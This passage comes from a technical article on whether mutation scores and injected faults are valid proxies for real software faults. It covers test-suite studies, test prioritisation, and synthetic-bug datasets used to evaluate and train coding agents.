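similarity = tests that detect both
             / √(tests that detect the mutant × tests that detect the real fault)
```

If 10 tests detect the real fault and 40 tests kill the mutant, including all of those 10, the similarity is 10/√400, or 0.5. Only about 1% of the mutants scored above 0.5. Yet half of the real faults had at least one mutant with a similarity of 0.9 or more. So good matches exist for many faults, but a mutation score weights every mutant equally, and the few that behave like the real fault barely affect it. (Gay and Salahirad's figure of one close match in ten came from mutating only the lines that developers had fixed.)

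Fixing the suite size also makes the correlation look small, because random suites with the same number of tests have similar mutation scores. In the Space experiment, 80% of the suites killed between 72% and 78% of the mutants. When scores differ so little, whether a suite detects a fault depends mostly on chance, and even a real relationship produces a low correlation.

### How a weak correlation can still be useful

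Papadakis and colleagues then ranked the suites of each size by mutation score and compared the top tenth with all suites of that size. The top suites were significantly more likely to detect the fault for 138 of the 231 Java faults and 59 of the 68 C faults. For those faults, the improvement averaged 11 percentage points in Java and 46 in C. For the other 40% of the Java faults, there was no clear evidence that choosing the top suites helped.

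It may seem odd that a correlation near 0.1 can go with gains of this size. Suppose there are 1,000 suites with the same number of tests, 100 at each mutation score from 51% to 60%, and that they find a real fault as follows (again with invented numbers):

| Mutation score | Suites | Suites that find the real fault |
|---|---|---|
| 51% to 59% | 900 | 180 (20%) |
| 60% | 100 | 50 (50%) |

The correlation between mutation score and fault detection is only 0.11, because the score makes no difference for nine suites in ten. But a suite picked from the top group has a 50% chance of finding the fault, compared with 23% for a suite picked at random. The correlation measures how well a straight line fits all 1,000 suites, while a tester only needs the top group to be better than the rest.

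Real suites seem to behave somewhat like this. Papadakis and colleagues cite two earlier studies, one on small Pascal and Fortran programs and one on large C programs, in which fault detection improved mainly at the highest mutation scores. In the example, a team that raises its score from 51% to 59% gains no fault detection. Mutants can therefore be a good target for someone prepared to kill nearly all of them but a poor way to compare two suites with middling scores.

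### Whether size is really a confounder

In *Revisiting the Relationship Between Fault Detection, Test Adequacy Criteria, and Test Set Size* (2020), Chen, Gopinath and colleagues, several of whom had worked on the 2014 study, reject both the idea that test suite size is a confounder and the practice of holding it constant. They argue that large suites with low mutation scores and small suites with high ones hardly occur in practice, so grouping random suites by size creates comparisons that no developer has to make.

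They built some suites as a tester with a target might, picking tests at random and keeping only those that killed a mutant the suite hadn't already killed. For comparison, they built others by keeping only tests that ran new code. Over 231 real faults, the suites aimed at mutants found more on average but were also substantially larger, so this result alone doesn't show whether mutants are a better guide than coverage or just a reason to write more tests.

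Whether to fix test suite size depends on the purpose of the experiment. If a team writes tests to kill mutants and ends up with more tests, the extra tests are part of the benefit, and fixing the size would hide some of it. But someone who wants to use mutants in place of real faults needs to know whether the same qualities help a suite detect both, apart from its number of tests. Benchmarks use mutants this way, so the correlations of 0.05 to 0.20, measured with size fixed, are more relevant, even if they are somewhat pessimistic.

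The number of tests is also a crude measure when the tests are of different kinds. In Just and colleagues' experiment, a tool designed only to make programs crash produced suites averaging almost 48,000 tests, and 0.6% of those suites detected the real fault. Another tool, designed to run every branch of the code, produced suites averaging 21 tests, and 21% of those suites detected it.

### Whether testing techniques keep their order

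Researchers often use mutants to compare testing techniques, which is closer to comparing agents than choosing between suites is. Test prioritisation is a convenient case. When a full test run takes hours, a prioritisation technique reorders the tests so that the ones likely to expose a fault run early. The usual measure is the average percentage of faults detected, or APFD:

```text
APFD = 1 − (TF₁ + TF₂ + … + TFₘ) / (n × m) + 1 / (2n)
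```

Here n is the number of tests, m is the number of faults, and TFᵢ is the position of the first test that detects fault i. With 20 tests and one fault, the APFD is 0.875 if the third test detects it and 0.375 if the thirteenth does. If only one test can detect the fault, the average APFD over random test orders is 0.5.

Luo, Moran and colleagues (2018), in *Assessing Test Case Prioritization on Real Faults and Mutants*, ran eight techniques on the 357 Java faults and on more than 35,000 mutants of the same programs. The table gives the average APFD, with each technique's rank in brackets:

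| What the technique puts first | Real faults | Mutants |
|---|---|---|
| Tests on the most varied topics | 0.700 (1) | 0.832 (3) |
| Tests with the most dissimilar text | 0.696 (2) | 0.834 (2) |
| Random tests, spread far apart in coverage | 0.657 (3) | 0.800 (5) |
| Tests that run the most code | 0.610 (4) | 0.757 (7) |
| An order evolved by a genetic algorithm | 0.600 (5) | 0.784 (6) |
| Tests that call the most new methods | 0.597 (6) | 0.818 (4) |
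| Tests that call the most methods | 0.594 (7) | 0.743 (8) |
| Tests that run the most new code | 0.583 (8) | 0.897 (1) |

Every technique scores higher on mutants than on real faults, and the one that scores highest on mutants scores lowest on real faults. Luo and colleagues measure the agreement between the two rankings with Kendall's rank correlation, which is the number of pairs of techniques ranked in the same order on mutants and real faults, minus the number ranked in opposite orders, divided by the total number of pairs. Of the 28 pairs here, 16 are in the same order and 12 are in opposite orders, so the correlation is (16 − 12)/28, or 0.14.

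Much of the disagreement comes from the technique in the last row. Without it, 16 of the remaining 21 pairs agree and the correlation rises to 0.52. The real-fault results are also noisy, with differences between individual techniques too small to be statistically significant. The study therefore shows that a single technique with a particular advantage on mutants can go from last place to first, but not that mutants distort rankings in general.

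Removing the mutants that are trivial to kill, or that die whenever a harder one does, turned an average overestimate of about 20% into an underestimate of about 3%. The rank correlation did not improve and was slightly negative, at −0.07. Making injected faults harder until the average score looks realistic therefore does not necessarily make the ranking more trustworthy. The choice of measure affected the ranking more. When Luo and colleagues took into account how long each test runs, the rank correlation was 0.57 with all mutants and 0.64 with the reduced set.

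Whether real faults had coupled mutants also made some difference. Luo and colleagues calculated the rank correlation separately for each program, and it averaged 0.29 for real faults with coupled mutants and zero for those that no obvious operator could imitate. The correlation was much higher for the Closure compiler, where many real faults are in conditions that mutation operators also change, than for a library that mostly handles text and arrays.

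Paterson, Kapfhammer and colleagues (2018), in *Using Controlled Numbers of Real Faults and Mutants*, offer an explanation for the odd result with new code. In their sample of faults from the same Java collection, an average of 57 tests could detect each mutant, but only about 3 could detect each real fault. A technique that prioritizes running new code will soon reach one of the 57. Running the faulty line usually isn't enough to find a real fault, because the test also has to put the program into the right state.

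Paterson and colleagues also compared prioritisation with shuffling the tests. Putting new code first gave a better order than shuffling in 66% to 80% of comparisons on mutants, depending on the program, but in only 37% to 58% on real faults, where shuffling was clearly better for one program. A researcher who used only mutants would have recommended a technique that does about as well as shuffling on real faults. The two prioritisation studies are not fully independent, because both took their real faults from the collection that Just and colleagues assembled.

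### Tests that a model writes

Mutation score is attractive for grading tests written by a language model because an evaluator can calculate it for any working program without knowing of any real faults. But models can easily write thousands of tests, so suite size is more of a problem than with human testers. If one model writes 400 tests for the booking site and another writes 40, the first will probably kill more mutants whether or not its tests are good. To compare the quality of the tests, an evaluator could score random samples of equal size from each model's suite. The scores of the full suites are still useful to a buyer who doesn't mind running 400 tests.

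A fair comparison of sizes leaves a deeper problem with what the tests expect. Just and colleagues generated their suites from the repaired programs and then ran them on the faulty ones. Two of the three tools write tests that expect whatever the program currently does, so these tests expected the right behaviour. In ordinary development, the fault is already in the code when someone asks for tests. A model that reads the booking site, sees that it refuses the Auckland customer, and takes this to be correct might write:

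```python
assert not can_cancel(auckland_booking, june_6)
```

The faulty site counts 13 days for this customer, so the test kills a mutant that changes `>= 14` to `>= 13`. The test raises the mutation score even though it expects the faulty behaviour, so it passes now and will fail once somebody fixes the time zone. Mutants are changes to the existing code, and a suite can be very good at detecting them even when that code is wrong.

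An evaluator can test for this by giving the model the faulty version of a program and a description of what the program should do, then counting how many known real faults make the model's tests fail. Each test should also pass on the repaired version, since otherwise a model could score well by writing tests that always fail. Comparing these counts with mutation scores, at equal suite sizes, would measure how well mutation scores predict the detection of real faults by model-written tests.

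### When the third factor is a stronger model

General ability could be a confounder for coding agents, as suite size is for tests. A stronger model reads code and follows instructions better and makes fewer careless edits, so it should repair more faults, both injected and real. A larger compute budget, which lets an agent make more attempts or run the tests more often, could also raise both scores. The two scores would then correlate across a wide range of agents even if injected faults were no more related to real faults than any other programming exercise is.

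One check is to calculate a partial correlation, which estimates how closely two scores are related after removing what a third can predict. Call the injected-fault score i, the real-fault score r, and some separate measure of general programming strength s:

```text
partial correlation of i and r, given s
    = (r_ir − r_is × r_rs) / √((1 − r_is²) × (1 − r_rs²))
```

Suppose agents' scores on injected and real faults correlate at 0.8, and each score correlates with general strength at 0.9. The partial correlation, controlling for general strength, is (0.8 − 0.81)/0.19, or about −0.05, so general strength accounts for the whole 0.8 correlation. With a dozen agents, this estimate would be very uncertain. A cleaner experiment would keep the underlying model and the budget fixed, vary the tools and instructions around the model, and test whether the versions that repair more injected faults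 also repair more real ones.

How much a confounder matters depends on the decision. Someone choosing between a small old model and a large new one can rely on a correlation that is due entirely to general strength, because the stronger agent is the better choice. The same benchmark may be useless for choosing between two agents of about equal strength, just as mutation scores were little help in choosing between random suites of equal size. If one of those agents is especially good with injected faults, like the technique that ran new code first, the benchmark could even favour the agent that is worse with real faults.

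The claim that an agent has improved is the most open to error. When a developer trains an agent on injected faults, its score can go up without any gain in general strength, and a correlation measured across other agents can't show whether this has happened. Controlling for general strength can also mislead. If the training makes the agent better at programming in general, that gain was its purpose, and controlling for it would make successful training look worthless. The developer can avoid both mistakes by testing the agent on real faults before and after the training, with the same budget each time.

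## How closely injected faults resemble real ones

Testing an agent on real faults before and after training requires a supply of real faults, which most evaluators lack. Many have tried instead to make injected faults more realistic. "Realistic" can mean at least four things:

1. The edit has the same shape, so it changes about as many lines and files as a real fault.
2. The mistake is of a type that real programs contain, and the types occur in about the same proportions.
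3. People can't tell the injected fault from a real one.
4. Practice at repairing injected faults makes an agent better at repairing real ones.

A dataset can have any of these without the others. On the booking site, changing `>= 14` to `> 14` and changing `booking.start` to `booking.end` are edits of the same size, but the first moves a boundary and the second makes the code read the wrong date. The Auckland fault would still be a time-zone fault if the whole site were a single file and the repair took one line. Any engineer would believe that `> 14` was a real mistake, but a benchmark of 500 such mistakes would not resemble any real project's history. An agent could also improve by practising on implausible faults, such as a deleted function, if the practice taught it to search a large project and run the tests.

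### How four datasets make their faults

In SWE-smith, Yang and colleagues made faults in five ways, which leave edits of very different sizes:

| Method | Tasks | Median lines edited | Median tests broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model told to insert a bug | 17,887 | 3 | 4 |
| Rule-based change | 15,641 | 5 | 7 |
| Several faults from one file or module combined | 10,092 | 11 | 15 |
| Model rewriting a function | 4,173 | 24 | 4 |
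| Pull request reversed | 2,344 | 14 | 3 |

Two-thirds of the tasks come from the top two rows, so most of the dataset consists of small, deliberate changes. Reversed pull requests, which undo a developer's proposed change to a project, make up only 5%. Yang and colleagues tried to reverse any pull request that changed Python files, whether or not it fixed a bug, so some of these faults may be missing features.

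*SWE-Synth* (Pham, Phan and colleagues, 2025) created faults only by having a model rewrite code. The model rewrote either one function or every method in a class, and it could see the rest of the file. In one example, it left out the handling of invalid input when rewriting some decoding code. In another, it chose a library function that does nearly the same job but gives slightly different output. Pham and colleagues compare these mistakes to those of a developer who doesn't know the code well.

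For 41% of the faults, they chose which code to rewrite in proportion to the number of tests that run it. If 30 tests run `can_cancel` and 10 run the function that prints receipts, the model rewrites `can_cancel` three times as often. This puts faults in code that matters to the program, but it also concentrates them in the most heavily tested code, while faults like Auckland's survive in code that few tests run.

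In BugPilot, Sonwane and colleagues gave the same agent two jobs. In BugInstruct, the agent has to plant a bug so subtle that nobody could find it by reading the code. The prompt suggests several kinds, such as two objects that share one list, or a global variable that changes as a side effect. In FeatAdd, the agent builds a new feature and tries not to break anything. If all the tests still pass, it keeps changing the code until some fail. A developer would stop once the tests pass, so even these accidental faults are a little contrived.

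For SWE-at-Scale, Chen and colleagues filtered more than 134,000 problem reports and their fixes down to 13,407 fixes from 688 projects. They trained a fairly small model on these fixes to read a whole correct file and write a patch that breaks it. A second version, SWE-at-Scale+, first describes the fault in words. Another model then implements the description, which is presented as an ordinary change request with no mention of a bug.

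### The size of the edit

Testing researchers worried about the size of injected faults long before coding agents existed. In *Mutations*, Gopinath, Jensen and Groce sampled code changes from more than 5,000 projects in C, Java, Python and Haskell and compared them with mutation operators, the rules used to inject faults. They measured the size of each change in tokens, the smallest units of code, such as `>=` or `booking`. A typical fault involved three or four tokens and seldom matched any operator. They also cite a study in which 21% of 296 errors in the typesetting program TeX were single-token changes.

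Many real faults are still small. By the figures of Gopinath and colleagues, the share of bug fixes that change a single place is about a quarter in C and half in Python. (They used a classifier to find the fixes, and it was right 79% of the time, so these shares are approximate.)

Mutation operators can match real faults less closely in specialized software. *Real Faults in Deep Learning Fault Benchmarks* (2024) reports that existing operators could reproduce only 20% of the faults in those benchmarks. Excluding two datasets that the mutation tool was poorly suited to raised the share to 43%.

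For agent datasets, the usual standard of comparison is SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real tasks that engineers checked for solvability. Sonwane and colleagues compared its patches with those of several training datasets, including R2E-Gym, which reverses developers' past changes:

| Dataset | Origin of the faults | Average files changed | Average net lines added |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | Ordinary development | 1.2 | 5.6 |
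| R2E-Gym | Developers' changes reversed | 2.6 | 36.0 |
| SWE-smith | Mostly small deliberate changes | 1.2 | −3.2 |
| BugInstruct | Agent told to insert a bug | 1.3 | 12.4 |
| FeatAdd | Agent adding a feature | 4.2 | 415.9 |

FeatAdd patches touch more than three times as many files as SWE-bench Verified patches and are about eleven times as long. But a SWE-bench patch is a repair, while a FeatAdd patch is the whole change that introduced the fault, including the parts of the new feature that work. For the Auckland fault, the repair touches two files, but the change that created the booking database may have touched a dozen. A fairer comparison would set FeatAdd patches against the changes that introduced real faults, or compare the smallest repairs on both sides. Without such a comparison, the figure of 4.2 files doesn't show that an agent has to edit many files to repair a FeatAdd fault.

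Wei, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL*, check that each file changed by an injected fault visibly contributes to it. They restore each file alone and rerun the tests, rejecting the whole item if restoring any one of the files fails to make at least one failing test pass. Applied to FeatAdd, the same check would separate the files that cause the failure from those that merely hold the new feature.

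Patches that rewrite a function have a similar problem, because their median of 24 lines in SWE-smith includes code that does the same thing as the original but is written differently. Chen and colleagues left these patches out of their size comparison for this reason. SWE-at-Scale faults changed 18.8 lines on average and SWE-at-Scale+ faults 18.5, compared with 14.3 in SWE-bench Verified, so these injected faults are somewhat larger than real ones but of the same order of magnitude.

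Pham and colleagues measured repairs instead, which averaged 5.7 lines and 1.06 files. These averages cover only the 1,661 of 9,459 faults that an agent repaired successfully. If the remaining faults need larger repairs, the true average is higher.

### The type of fault

Sonwane and colleagues used a language model to sort faults into common types. SWE-smith's faults lean towards errors in logic and conditions, as one would expect from small local changes. Most BugInstruct faults involve either bookkeeping, such as a stale cache, or data that one part of the program changes while another is still using it. The prompt suggests faults of this kind, so the prompt's wording probably explains the skew as much as any tendency of the model does. FeatAdd faults spread across the types much as the real faults in SWE-bench and R2E-Gym do, even though FeatAdd's patches are far larger.

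A match across broad types is fairly weak evidence that injected faults resemble real ones, since "logic" can cover both a faulty comparison such as `> 14` and an algorithm that is wrong throughout. An even mix of types also isn't necessarily realistic. Chen and colleagues deliberately sampled their training fixes to balance the types, as far as the available fixes allowed, and present the balanced output as an advantage over SWE-smith. An even mix helps an evaluator find which types an agent can't handle. To estimate how often the agent will succeed at work, the evaluator needs faults in the proportions that occur there, or has to reweight the results to match them.

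Variety within a single file is a separate matter. Chen and colleagues had each method attack the same 50 files up to 200 times apiece and measured the variety of the resulting faults by their entropy:

```text
H = −Σ p(k) × log₂ p(k)
```

Here p(k) is the share of a file's usable faults that are of type k. H is 0 if all the faults are of one type, 1 if they are split evenly between two types, and 2 if they are split evenly among four. SWE-at-Scale averaged 2.06, and a general model told to insert bugs averaged 1.22. The general model also produced more duplicates, with 62% of its usable patches distinct, compared with 88% for SWE-at-Scale.

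These comparisons don't cover how the faults behave. *Syntactic Versus Semantic Similarity of Artificial and Real Faults in Mutation Testing* criticizes most research on realistic faults for judging success by the text of the edit, typically by the number of tokens changed or by BLEU, a score for overlap between texts. *IBIR* (2020) is an exception. It describes a tool that uses bug reports to inject faults resembling particular real ones, and it measures the resemblance by behaviour, on a scale from 0 to 1. When the tool injected 100 faults per real fault, the best one scored above 0.5 for more than half of the real faults. Ordinary mutants scored significantly lower, but many of the tool's own faults also had low scores.

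Another approach is to imitate a misunderstanding instead of a slip. *Intent-Based Mutation Testing* (2026) proposes altering the description of what a program should do to get a similar but different implementation. On the booking site, "at least 14 days" might become "at least 14 working days". The resulting code could implement the wrong rule correctly. Petrović and colleagues found no obvious mutation operator for this kind of fault at Google.

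### Whether people can tell the difference

Pham and colleagues showed 11 people with Python experience a mixture of real and SWE-Synth bugs. Each item had the faulty code, a fix, the error log and a short description written by a model. The participants labelled each bug real or synthetic:

| | Labelled real | Labelled synthetic | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real bugs | 125 | 68 | 65% |
| Synthetic bugs | 101 | 83 | 45% |

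Participants correctly labelled bugs as real or synthetic in 55% of 377 answers, where guessing would give 50%. They did better on real bugs partly because they answered "real" 60% of the time overall. However, they labelled 45% of the synthetic bugs synthetic and only 35% of the real ones, so they may have noticed some difference. If the answers were independent, a result this far from 50% would arise by chance about one time in twenty. But they weren't fully independent, because each person gave about 34.

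A score near 50% can mean that the imitations are good, or that the participants had too little information or didn't try very hard. A control would help separate these explanations. If the same people could easily pick out random mutants, their failure to pick out SWE-Synth bugs would be stronger evidence that those bugs resemble real ones.

The test by Chen and colleagues included a similar control. Three engineers compared each synthetic fault and its problem report with a real one from the same context, and chose the one they would be more likely to encounter in real development. By majority vote, they chose the synthetic fault in 55.9% of comparisons for SWE-at-Scale and 61.2% for SWE-at-Scale+. They chose faults from a model rewriting a function in at most 51.8% of comparisons, and faults from a model told to insert a bug far less often. So the engineers could detect at least one kind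 of artificial fault.

The engineers probably chose whichever fault seemed more typical, so the 61% rate for SWE-at-Scale+ faults doesn't show that they are more realistic than real ones. A perfect imitation would be chosen half the time. Most engineers would presumably expect to meet `> 14` more often than a database that discards the venue's time zone, although only the time-zone fault arose in development. Real faults include many odd ones, and a generator that leaves these out could be chosen more often for that reason. The reports may also have influenced the engineers, since a model wrote the synthetic ones and may have written more clearly than users do.

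Both tests also evaluate faults one at a time. If a generator produced the same believable time-zone mistake in 1,000 projects, each copy would pass, but the collection would not resemble the faults of real development. One could instead show engineers a set of 50 real faults and a set of 50 injected faults from the same project and ask which set is real.

Software may also detect differences that people miss. In *Anchored Self-Play for Code Repair*, Choi, Kaya and colleagues (2026) collected faults from four sources, some made by people and some by models, for the same short Python tasks. They converted each edit into a list of numbers that places similar code close together. A fault's nearest neighbours from other tasks tended to come from the same source. An agent trained on one source could therefore learn patterns that the others lack, even if no human rater would see them.

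### Whether practice carries over to real faults

In most training on injected faults, a strong model attempts the tasks and a weaker model learns to imitate its successful attempts. Yang and colleagues trained a model on about 5,000 such attempts, which raised its score on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real tasks, by 33 points to 40.2%.

Some of this comes from working habits that the agent learns from the way tasks are set up, rather than from learning about faults. In one experiment, Yang and colleagues kept the faults the same and varied the problem reports. After training on model-written reports, the agent tried to reproduce the bug in 379 of 500 real tasks. After training on reports that consisted of a failing test and its output, it did so in 127. Such habits can carry over to real tasks even when the training faults are quite unrealistic.

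Testing whether the source of the faults matters requires holding the amount of training fixed. The table shows two such comparisons, with results as the percentage of SWE-bench Verified tasks resolved. Sonwane and colleagues started with a model already trained on 5,600 successful attempts and added about 1,200 from each source. Yang and colleagues trained a much smaller model on about 500 attempts from each source.

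| Source of the training faults | Sonwane and colleagues | Yang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| No additional training | 49.9 | |
| Model told to insert a bug | 49.9 | 5.7 |
| Developers' changes reversed | 50.7 | 9.2 |
| Mixture of SWE-smith methods | 50.5 | |
| Rule-based changes | | 8.6 |
| Model rewriting a function | | 8.8 |
| Agent adding a feature | 51.9 | |

FeatAdd did best in the BugPilot comparison, but its lead was only about ten tasks out of 500 over no additional training and about six over reversed changes. The starting model had already been trained on reversed changes and SWE-smith faults, so FeatAdd may have helped partly by being new, although BugInstruct faults were also new and didn't help at all. When Sonwane and colleagues repeated the FeatAdd training with a model less than half the size, the score fell from 41.1% to 40.4%. It rose to 42.2% when they used reinforcement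 learning, in which the model learns from its own attempts. These results are encouraging for FeatAdd but far from proof that realism made the difference.

In Yang and colleagues' comparison, the margins of error are 1.5 to 1.8 points, so the top three sources of injected faults are effectively tied. Rule-based changes, the least realistic of the three, trained the model about as well as reversed pull requests.

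Both studies got their worst results from telling a model to insert a bug. Wei and colleagues found the same with a different kind of training, self-play, in which one model alternates between breaking a project and repairing it. When they told the model to introduce a bug, it ended up making trivial edits, such as changing `var = 0` to `var = 1`, and learned least from them. It learned more from deleting and then restoring large pieces of code, and most from a mixture of deletions and reversals of past code changes.

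This is odd if realism is what matters, because Wei and colleagues describe deletions as less natural than real bugs. Small size can't fully explain it either, since rule-based changes are also small and made good training data. A plausible explanation is repetition. Rules spread changes over many kinds of code, while a model told to break something often makes the same few kinds of change, as the entropy figures suggest.

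Self-play improved the model's score by 10.4 points on SWE-bench Verified and by 7.8 on the harder SWE-Bench Pro. It also beat training on human-written problem reports and tests from the same projects. However, the gain depends on the setup. *Socratic-SWE* (2026) reports a gain of 4.4 points on SWE-bench Verified from three rounds of the same method.

Pham and colleagues compared injected faults with real ones by training a model on 1,000 successful attempts from each. On SWE-bench Lite, a 300-task subset of SWE-bench, the model resolved 11.0% of tasks before training, 11.7% after training on injected faults and 11.3% after training on real ones, so the similar scores mostly show that neither kind helped much. Both kinds did help on 317 other real Python bugs, where the model went from 11.7% to 17.7% with injected faults and to 19.6% with real ones. SWE-Synth's better-known result on SWE-bench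 Lite, 15.3% with injected faults against 13% with real ones, came from training on almost four times as many injected faults as real ones. Supplying more faults is a legitimate advantage of injection, but it isn't evidence that each injected fault is as useful for training as a real one.

There is good evidence that training on injected faults can make an agent better at repairing real ones. The improvement claim goes further, because it assumes that a gain on injected faults indicates a gain on real ones. The comparisons above can't test this, since they score the trained models only on real tasks. Choi and colleagues tracked both kinds of score in a self-play experiment. The model kept improving at repairing bugs from a fixed copy of the bug generator, but its score on faults from the four outside sources rose early in training and then fell, most of all on those that people helped create.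 The reward depended on whether the tests failed and how hard the bug was to repair, so nothing kept the generator's bugs realistic.

Choi and colleagues then rewarded the generator for edits that resembled a reference set of faults and mixed some of these faults into the repair training. The table shows the percentage of faults repaired, by what the reference set contained. Each column has 127 faults, so one fault accounts for 0.8 percentage points.

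| Reference set | Hand-seeded faults | Model errors edited by people | Errors by Qwen-7B | Errors by gpt-oss-20b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.7 | 31.5 | 8.7 | 12.6 |
| Hand-seeded faults only | 67.5 | 37.8 | 11.8 | 11.0 |
| Model errors only | 65.4 | 41.7 | 13.4 | 17.3 |
| All four sources | 65.0 | 37.0 | 21.3 | 21.3 |

Human-made reference faults helped most with human-made faults and slightly lowered the score on errors by gpt-oss-20b. The full mixture helped most with model errors. The scores in the hand-seeded column differ by only a few faults, but the gains on model errors are larger. A developer who trains an agent on generated bugs therefore has good reason to keep a separate set of faults from the source the agent is meant to handle, and to stop training when the score on that set begins to fall.

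### When models write the code

Models now write much of the code that agents have to repair, so the real faults that a benchmark should resemble are changing. SWE-bench's tasks come from the histories of established projects, mostly from before this shift, so injected faults that closely match them resemble the mistakes of human developers.

Choi and colleagues compared faults from four sources. For the hand-seeded faults, annotators made one to four small edits to a correct program. For the edited faults, they changed a model's wrong answer while keeping it wrong. The other two sources are failed attempts by two models, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B and gpt-oss-20b, to solve the task. Only the faults in these failed attempts are real in the strict sense, because the benchmark's "human" faults are injected.

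Of the two models, Qwen-7B tends to confuse data types and misuse libraries, while gpt-oss-20b more often misses special cases and constraints. In one task, the program has to add up each row of a table, analyse the sums and plot the result. The annotator injected a fault by changing a setting of the analysis and a detail of the plot. Both models instead added up the columns and built the rest of the program on those wrong totals. Their code is consistent with a misreading of the task, which is hard to imitate by making a small change to a correct program.

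Methods in which a model writes code and happens to get it wrong, such as function rewriting and FeatAdd, therefore have an advantage they lacked when people wrote most code. Their faults can be samples of the mistakes models make in practice, rather than imitations of human mistakes, provided that the model and its instructions resemble those in use. But Qwen-7B and gpt-oss-20b are small models that differ from each other, and stronger ones will probably differ again, so a collection of model-made faults may become outdated when the model that made it does.

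Another problem is that FeatAdd collects faults that an agent at work would usually find by running the tests and repair before submitting its change. It misses faults that, like Auckland's, get past the tests.

Wei and colleagues partly reproduce this situation. Their model removes or weakens some of the tests that reveal its bug, so that the remaining suite misses it, and the repairing agent receives the missing tests as a specification. They also reuse failed repairs by leaving the unsuccessful patch in the code and starting another attempt from there. Any fault the patch introduced is accidental, since the agent was trying to repair the code, but it is added to a fault that was planted deliberately.

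A more direct source would be changes that agents wrote, developers accepted and someone later found to be faulty. However, collecting these faults depends on people discovering them, and by the time there are enough for a benchmark, newer models may be making different mistakes.

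## Whether injected faults are easier or harder to fix

Agents may repair injected faults far more or less often than real ones, even though people may be unable to tell the two apart. Difficulty depends on who is repairing the fault and with what resources, so here it means the resolve rate of a stated agent (a model with its tools and instructions) under a stated budget. The tools alone make some difference. Sonwane and colleagues list scores for Claude Sonnet 4 on SWE-bench Verified ranging from 66.6% to 70.8% across three sets of tools.

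Even a careful description of an experiment can leave out details that affect the result. In their SWE-at-Scale experiments, Chen and colleagues ran GPT-5.4-mini in an agent program called mini-SWE-agent, with output randomness set to zero and up to 250 actions per task, and it resolved 69.6% of SWE-bench Verified. *Schrödinger's Code Repository* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026), by a partly overlapping team, reports the same model, program, randomness and limit, but a rate of 46.8%. That 23-point difference is as large as many gaps between the rates for injected and real faults, so a fair comparison needs both rates from the same experiment.

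### Three models and four sources of faults

In BugPilot, Sonwane and colleagues ran three models on faults from four sources, using the same tools. The table shows the percentage of faults each model resolved and its score on SWE-bench Verified with those tools.

| Source of the faults | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4o | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (real) | 66.9 | 29.3 | 65.7 |
| R2E-Gym (developers' changes reversed) | 63.5 | 32.8 | 68.7 |
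| SWE-smith (mostly small deliberate changes) | 65.9 | 29.4 | 77.5 |
| BugInstruct (agent told to insert a bug) | 54.6 | 13.4 | 67.8 |
| FeatAdd (agent adding a feature) | 41.4 | 18.5 | 53.4 |

FeatAdd faults were harder than the real tasks for all three models. For the other sources, whether the faults were harder or easier depends on the model. SWE-smith faults were about as hard as real ones for Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o, but GPT-5's resolution rate was 12 percentage points higher on them than on real ones. BugInstruct faults were harder than real ones for Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o but slightly easier for GPT-5. GPT-4o did worst on BugInstruct faults, while the other two models did worst on FeatAdd faults.

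Selection may explain some of FeatAdd's difficulty. Claude Sonnet 4 wrote the features, and only its mistakes became tasks, so the tasks concentrate on code that Claude Sonnet 4 finds hard to get right. But GPT-5 didn't write any of that code, and its score was also 24 points lower on FeatAdd than on SWE-smith.

Difficulty also varies within SWE-smith. Yang and colleagues gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet 1,000 faults from each of four methods. It repaired 802 of the bugs that a model had inserted on request, 745 of the rule-based changes, 557 of the reversed pull requests and 507 of the rewritten functions. One would probably expect small deliberate changes to be easier to repair than reversals of developers' work, as they were here.

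### The same files, broken in different ways

The BugPilot sources draw on different projects, so some of the differences between them may come from the projects rather than the faults. Chen and colleagues largely removed this problem. For each of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, they took the project with the real fix in place and gave each injection method up to five attempts to break the file the fix had changed. Four models released in 2026 then tried to repair the injected faults. The table shows the percentage resolved and, in brackets, the model that made the faults.

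| Tasks | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | GPT-5.4-mini | GLM-5.3-Flash | Qwen3.8-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 92 | 70 | 94 | 97 |
| DeepSWE | 54 | 24 | 63 | 59 |
| Bug on request (DeepSeek-V4-Flash) | 80 | 36 | 58 | 64 |
| Bug on request (GPT-5.4-mini) | 75 | 56 | 59 | 67 |
| Bug on request (Qwen3.5-9B) | 78 | 40 | 52 | 65 |
| Function rewritten (DeepSeek-V4-Flash) | 68 | 25 | 47 | 56 |
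| Function rewritten (GPT-5.4-mini) | 61 | 32 | 45 | 56 |
| Function rewritten (Qwen3.5-9B) | 71 | 39 | 48 | 73 |
| FeatAdd (DeepSeek-V4-Flash) | 59 | 38 | 62 | 62 |
| SWE-at-Scale | 48 | 32 | 42 | 44 |
| SWE-at-Scale+ | 33 | 17 | 35 | 37 |

Every model scored 12 to 60 points lower on every injected set than on SWE-bench Verified. Even bugs that a model inserted on request, which were the easiest kind for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, are now much harder for these models than the real tasks.

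The files differ slightly between rows, because a method contributes no task for a file it fails to break. SWE-at-Scale+ produced a usable task for 94% of the 500 starting points and SWE-at-Scale for 73%. The FeatAdd scores equal 17, 11 and 18 out of 29, which suggests that its set has only about 29 tasks, too few to support strong conclusions.

Injected faults can also be compared with DeepSWE, a set of 113 long tasks that experts wrote for the benchmark, with solutions that nobody has merged into the public projects. These aren't real faults, because they didn't arise by accident, but no public fix existed for a model to learn. GPT-5.4-mini did better on eight of the nine injected sets than on DeepSWE, while GLM-5.3-Flash did worse on all nine. Whether injected faults count as hard therefore depends heavily on whether SWE-bench Verified is a fair reference.

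### Real faults whose fixes are public

SWE-bench Verified has probably become too easy because models have seen its fixes in training. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a test in which GPT-5 received each task and its fix, then had 15 turns to prompt another model to reveal details. All three models tested this way reproduced the fix, or exact wording from the problem report, for some of the tasks. Gemini 3 Flash, given little more than a task's identifier, produced the corrected line of code and its line number.

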